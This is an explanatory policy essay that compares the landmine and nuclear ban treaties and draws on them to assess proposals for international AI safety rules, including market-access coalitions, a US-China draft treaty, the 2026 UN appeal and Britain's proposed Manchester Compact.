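In May 1996, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which later hosted the talks on autonomous weapons, agreed by consensus to restrict anti-personnel mines but not ban them. Five months later Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments that wanted a ban to return to Ottawa and sign one by the end of 1997.

Negotiators wrote the Mine Ban Treaty in Oslo in September 1997. Only governments that had already endorsed a full ban on anti-personnel mines could take full part, and a two-thirds majority could settle disputes. The United States asked to keep its mines in South Korea and some that were packed with anti-tank weapons. The other governments refused, so President Clinton declined to sign. Russia, China, India and Pakistan also stayed out. In December, 122 countries signed without them, and the treaty took effect in March 1999.

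Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have since destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to *Landmine Monitor*, a yearbook that campaigners publish and the main source of figures on landmines. Countries outside the treaty changed too. The yearbook's estimate of their combined stocks fell from about 160 million in 1999 to fewer than 50 million. More than a dozen governments were laying mines in the late 1990s, but in most years of the 2010s researchers could confirm only a few doing so, such as Myanmar and Syria. The only reported American use in the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War was one incident in Afghanistan in 2002.

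The treaty did not cause all of this. Much of the fall in estimated stocks came when China said it held fewer than five million mines, far below an earlier outside estimate of 110 million. Congress had stopped American exports in 1992, before the treaty existed. American presidents' statements are better evidence that the ban influenced countries outside it. Clinton, Obama and Biden all said they wanted the United States to join eventually, though Biden also sent mines to Ukraine in 2024.

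Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania withdrew from the mine ban in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, because they feared a Russian invasion and wanted mines to slow it. Ukraine told the UN in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty during the war, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and a withdrawal can't take effect while the country leaving is at war. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay. About 160 countries remain members, but the withdrawals suggest that the ban was easiest to keep while governments didn't expect to need mines.

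### The nuclear ban

Supporters of nuclear disarmament tried a similar method 20 years later. They negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the UN in 2017, where a majority could adopt it, and 122 countries voted in favour. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against. The treaty took effect in January 2021 and had 74 parties by late 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states had joined, and neither had any NATO member, Japan, South Korea or Australia, all of which rely on American nuclear protection.

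The public in several of these allied countries disagreed with its government. In late 2020, a YouGov poll in six NATO members found that support for joining the treaty ranged from 77% in Belgium to 89% in Spain. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which had lobbied for the treaty, paid for the poll. In Japan, independent researchers Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog reported in 2020 that about 75% of respondents wanted their country to join, and that arguments against the treaty reduced this support but did not eliminate it.

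So far the treaty has had no visible effect on the arsenals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute counted about 9,620 warheads in military stockpiles at the start of 2021 and about 9,610 at the start of 2025. China's total grew from about 350 to 600 over the same period. Supporters reply that they meant the treaty to make nuclear weapons shameful, which could take decades. They may be right, but allied governments seem to have moved further from the treaty. Germany and Norway sent observers to the members' meetings in 2022 and 2023, then stayed away in 2025.

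| | Landmine ban | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1999 | 2021 |
| Parties | About 160 in 2026 | 74 in late 2025 |
| Members that gave up the weapon on joining | More than 90 destroyed stocks | None |
| Military value to those outside | Limited, with substitutes | Central to their defence |
| Change among those outside | Less use and very little trade | No reduction in total stockpiles |

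The table suggests why the two treaties had different effects. The states willing to give up landmines included Britain, France, Germany and Italy, all wealthy military powers that had made and owned them. Their decision showed American generals that a modern army could manage without landmines. No country that would have to disarm under the nuclear ban has joined it. South Africa and Kazakhstan, which have joined, once had nuclear weapons on their territory but got rid of them in the 1990s.

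### Whether treaties achieve their aims

Wide membership doesn't prove that a treaty changes anything. *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, a 2022 paper by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, reviewed 224 studies of treaties and pooled the results of the 82 it rated as higher in quality. Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. On average, treaties on the environment, human rights, the conduct of war, shipping and security did not.

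Hoffman and his colleagues also looked for features that governments could build into future treaties to make them more effective. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms seemed able to do this. When treaties did have an effect, it usually came while governments were negotiating and adopting them, rather than through years of legal process. The team took this as a sign that treaties work mainly by changing what governments regard as normal.

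These averages don't settle how well every treaty works, partly because most of the studies compared countries that had joined with countries that hadn't, or the same countries before and after joining. Governments that already planned to act are more likely to join, which makes a treaty look better than it is. If a treaty also improves the behaviour of outsiders, comparing them with members makes it look worse than it is. Suppose members and outsiders each laid 100,000 mines a year before a ban, and afterwards members laid 10,000 and outsiders 40,000. A researcher who used the outsiders as a baseline would credit the treaty with a reduction of only 30,000, even if it had caused both the members' cut of 90,000 and the outsiders' cut of 60,000.

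The result on enforcement has a similar problem. Governments tend to accept penalties in treaties they already expect to keep, such as trade deals that benefit all their members. Adding penalties to an AI treaty might therefore drive members away instead of making the treaty work. But the finding fits the Montreal Protocol, whose trade restrictions gave outsiders a reason to join, and it is a reason to doubt that a treaty without inspections or penalties would restrain AI companies.

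### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's AI convention requires members to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when AI systems are used, to assess the risks, and to give people a way to complain. Each member reports to a conference of the parties on what it has done, but the convention has no inspections or penalties.

The convention's exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier AI. Members don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security, and it excludes national defence entirely. It also excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless tests could interfere with human rights or democracy. A company could therefore train a dangerous model in its own laboratory without the convention applying, at least until testing began to affect people outside.

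In September 2026, the convention still needed four more ratifications to enter into force. It takes effect at least three months after the last of these, so it could not have been in force by early December. The United States signed it under President Biden, but the Trump administration has shown little interest in ratifying it.

### Access to markets

Willing states may have more influence as customers than as treaty members. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in an October 2026 commentary, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined markets only to AI companies that meet common safety rules. Companies would have to test models before release and let independent auditors check them. The governments would also share laboratories and report incidents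 to one another. LaForge and Orr want the governments to bring a common plan to the next global AI summit, in Geneva in June 2027.

President Macron of France has made a similar suggestion. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported in November that he wanted to require companies to accept the principles of his Paris Call for AI Security before entering markets, and that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call.

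Willing states have acted without the unwilling before. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries founded in 1989, writes rules against money laundering that aren't binding under international law. It publishes lists of countries that don't follow them, and banks then treat business with those countries as risky. The political scientist Julia Morse found that listed countries were quicker to pass laws against terrorist financing. In 2023, Robert Trager and colleagues drew on this model to suggest that an international body certify countries instead of companies. Members would refuse imports that depended on AI from uncertified countries and stop selling those countries AI chips.

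However, the task force had the support of the United States and the world's main financial centres, whereas a coalition of middle powers would be applying the same pressure to the United States. If Trager's body refused to certify American regulation, its members would have to block a large share of American goods and services, and the US government would probably retaliate. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose rules for technology companies he considered discriminatory.

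A coalition can also use access to its market to enforce inexpensive rules more easily than expensive ones. Suppose an AI company makes a profit of $10 billion a year in the coalition's countries. It would accept tests that cost it $1 billion a year, but it would leave those countries before giving up a model worth $30 billion a year elsewhere. European experience supports the claim that companies will accept inexpensive rules. In 2025 most leading American developers, though not Meta, signed the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose models, which helps them show that they comply with the AI Act and did not require them to stop training larger models.

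Companies can also use a model without selling it. According to the Russian edition of *Inc.* magazine, Britain's AI Security Institute warned in November 2026 that developers increasingly run their strongest models internally for months before release, and that some may never go on sale. A rule about sales would not apply to a model that a company kept in its Californian laboratory to help build the next one.

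The buyers also need the product. In June 2026, American export controls cut foreign users off from two of Anthropic's models, which suggests that the United States can use access as leverage too. If India kept its market open while its partners closed theirs, Indian companies would have better AI than their rivals, and the American developer would lose less by refusing the tests. Each member would therefore be tempted to leave the boycott to the others, as countries are in Barrett's model.

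### Drafts that begin with the United States and China

Other proposals start with the United States and China, which middle powers can't easily pressure. In November 2025, researchers at MIRI published a full draft treaty that those two countries would lead. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and allow those between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under supervision. Owners of more than 16 top-end chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban research that could bring superintelligence closer or make compliance harder to verify.

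Under this plan, the two powers would agree first and then deal with other countries. Countries that joined would keep access to existing AI services, while those that refused would face export controls and sanctions. As a last resort, members could act directly against a dangerous project. This reverses the method Canada used for landmines, and it makes sense if most of the danger comes from two countries. MIRI's researchers concede that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist.

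Middle powers could still prepare for such a deal. Mark Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, suggested one way in September 2026. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use*, he urged governments to spend more on hardware that can verify what AI chips are doing, so that a later agreement could include both China and the United States. Middle powers could do this without American or Chinese permission, and it would address a technical problem that the two powers would otherwise have to solve during their talks.

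### The September appeal and the Barbados summit

In September 2026, 22 leaders joined Finland and Norway at the UN in asking for human control of AI. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), they also asked developers to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to explore a new institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene countries when AI systems passed certain levels of capability.

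The appeal created no legal obligations and did not name those levels. The American, Chinese, British and French leaders did not sign it, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the German campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on. He argued that the EU and the United States could act sooner by enforcing existing laws, including those against hacking, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported.

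Two months later the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. According to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*, the organisers wanted to find common principles that countries could fit into their own systems, rather than adopt a treaty or binding rules. Many countries have few resources to apply such principles. The UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, said that rich countries had about 500 teams ready to respond to serious incidents, while the poorest group of countries had six.

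António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called for a worldwide framework for managing AI risks at the summit on 23 November. Reports differ on how much he asked for. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported that he wanted governments to develop it within a year and back it with independent oversight. The UN's own news service, in an article carried by allAfrica (2026), reported that he asked them to "begin discussions" on one. A government could satisfy the weaker request by attending a meeting. Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for either.

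### The Manchester Compact

Britain did not join the September appeal. The Armenian site Mitk quoted a person familiar with the government's thinking as saying that Andy Burnham wanted more cooperation but feared that signing formal agreements would alienate the White House. He chose to work through the G20, which includes the United States and China and which Britain leads in 2027.

Burnham told the UN in September that he wanted to copy the small working groups that the G20 set up after the 2008 financial crisis. Those groups agreed on principles that each country then put into practice itself, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026). His plan is for voluntary commitments that governments might later turn into national law. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet Office minister, had written to Burnham earlier that month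 calling for something stronger, a new treaty on the safe development of superintelligence, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*.

The plan became more urgent after the AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to Burnham. They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system builds a better one, which then builds the next, with little or no human help. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), they wrote that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". They also saw "no reliable evidence" that existing safety methods would be adequate for much stronger systems, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control*.

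Their evidence came partly from the companies. At OpenAI, the average researcher was managing AI agents that did almost six eight-hour days' worth of work every day, up from about half a day's worth at the start of 2026. The directors thought that even partial automation could be dangerous. If AI produced more code and experiments than people could check, companies would have to let other AI systems check them, and mistakes could pass into later models.

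De Zoete and Burnikell acknowledged that shortages of computing power or data could slow progress, and that many of their figures were the companies' own estimates. But waiting for certainty has a drawback, since clear signs of self-improvement might appear only after it has begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

Burnham presented the warning to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and set out four principles for the compact, which the Prime Minister's Office calls guardrails:

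| Principle | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in |
| Transparency | Developers disclose the risks they know about and report incidents quickly |
| Independent checks | Outside experts can judge whether developers are managing the risks |
| Public benefit | AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors |

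He wants G20 leaders to agree to the compact in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, but said the world could not wait until then to act. The institute was due to publish draft standards before the G20's meeting in Miami in December 2026. Inc. reported that the standards would be voluntary and cover how companies monitor their strongest models, what they disclose about automated research and how they manage risk.

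The American government is the most obvious obstacle. In September Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Associated Press reported. That month his administration persuaded the G20's members to endorse the Carolina Principles, under which governments should regulate AI sector by sector, avoid creating new regulators and consider the downsides of delaying useful products. Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* reported that the support was unanimous and that leaders were due to adopt the principles formally at the summit in Florida. Burnham would then have to seek agreement on independent checks from governments that had just promised to keep regulation light.

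Germany, Canada, Australia and the EU supported the Carolina Principles and, within weeks, the appeal for a possible new UN institution. The two documents don't directly contradict each other, because Britain could rely on existing bodies such as the AI Security Institute. But the endorsements suggest that a voluntary text may reveal little about a government's policy.

The American government can also limit the British institute's early access to new models, even though Britain has more money for testing. Mitk reported that the administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until American testers had confirmed that the models posed no threat to American systems. The Associated Press puts the American testing centre's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's.

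Burnham must also reconcile Beijing's ambitions with American reservations, according to the Greek site Enikos's summary of a Politico analysis. Business Standard reported that an account linked to China's state broadcaster had accused the United States of using safety limits to control the technology, and criticised Anthropic for keeping its strongest models from China. Beijing could see British standards, written with help from American companies, as another attempt at control. Asking those companies to share their models with Chinese testers would instead raise objections in Washington to giving China access.

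Burnham also faces disagreements inside his own government and a tight timetable, Enikos reports. He admitted that he had needed persuading to give AI its own cabinet minister. When he said it was unbelievable how quickly the issue had grown in importance, colleagues who knew more about technology mocked the remark in private messages. He now chairs a cabinet committee on AI, which gives him more control over the policy but doesn't ensure that other ministers will spend time on it.

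*How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026) argues that Britain can lead but needs both the United States and China to join. They may accept some of what Burnham wants. The companies in the White House Accord have already promised internal controls and outside audits, and both Trump and Xi say they want humans in control of military AI. A compact built from those promises could win every signature in Manchester, but it would leave companies free to train whatever they liked.

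### Norms for everyone or rules for the harmless

Supporters of coalitions think these groups can prepare the way for a wider agreement. Governments that test models together will learn which tests work, and their officials will get practice working together. In an emergency, adopting a text that 30 countries already use is easier than drafting a new one. If the United States changes policy under a later president, it could join rules that already exist, as it might have joined the landmine ban under Clinton's successors.

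Critics reply that a coalition without the leading developers would mostly restrain countries that pose little danger. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in a large sample of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. If every other country in the sample stopped training large models, about 90% of that computing power could still be used to train them. Guterres made a related point in Barbados when he said that the ability to turn AI into a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a few companies.

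The landmine comparison supports the critics. Landmine use fell partly because many of the willing states had mines to give up, whereas most of the countries keenest on frontier AI rules have no frontier developers. American generals could also see that allied armies fought well without mines. A country that has never had a frontier model can't show Washington that giving one up is safe. A treaty that limited training without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear ban in this respect.

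Rules for testing and reporting are more promising, because the willing states are important customers and can demand information about products sold to them. Governments would also learn more about the danger from the testing and reporting, which might change what the unwilling states think is in their interest. National laws can bind the companies, and governments can coordinate those laws through a voluntary agreement, so the rules don't need to be binding under international law.

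A few middle powers also have a stronger form of leverage that current proposals seldom use. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, factories in Taiwan produce most of those chips, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory used with them. Together, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could slow AI development in both the United States and China. But they depend on American military protection, and ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington could punish them quickly. They would be risking their security now to reduce a danger that the US government doesn't think requires a treaty.
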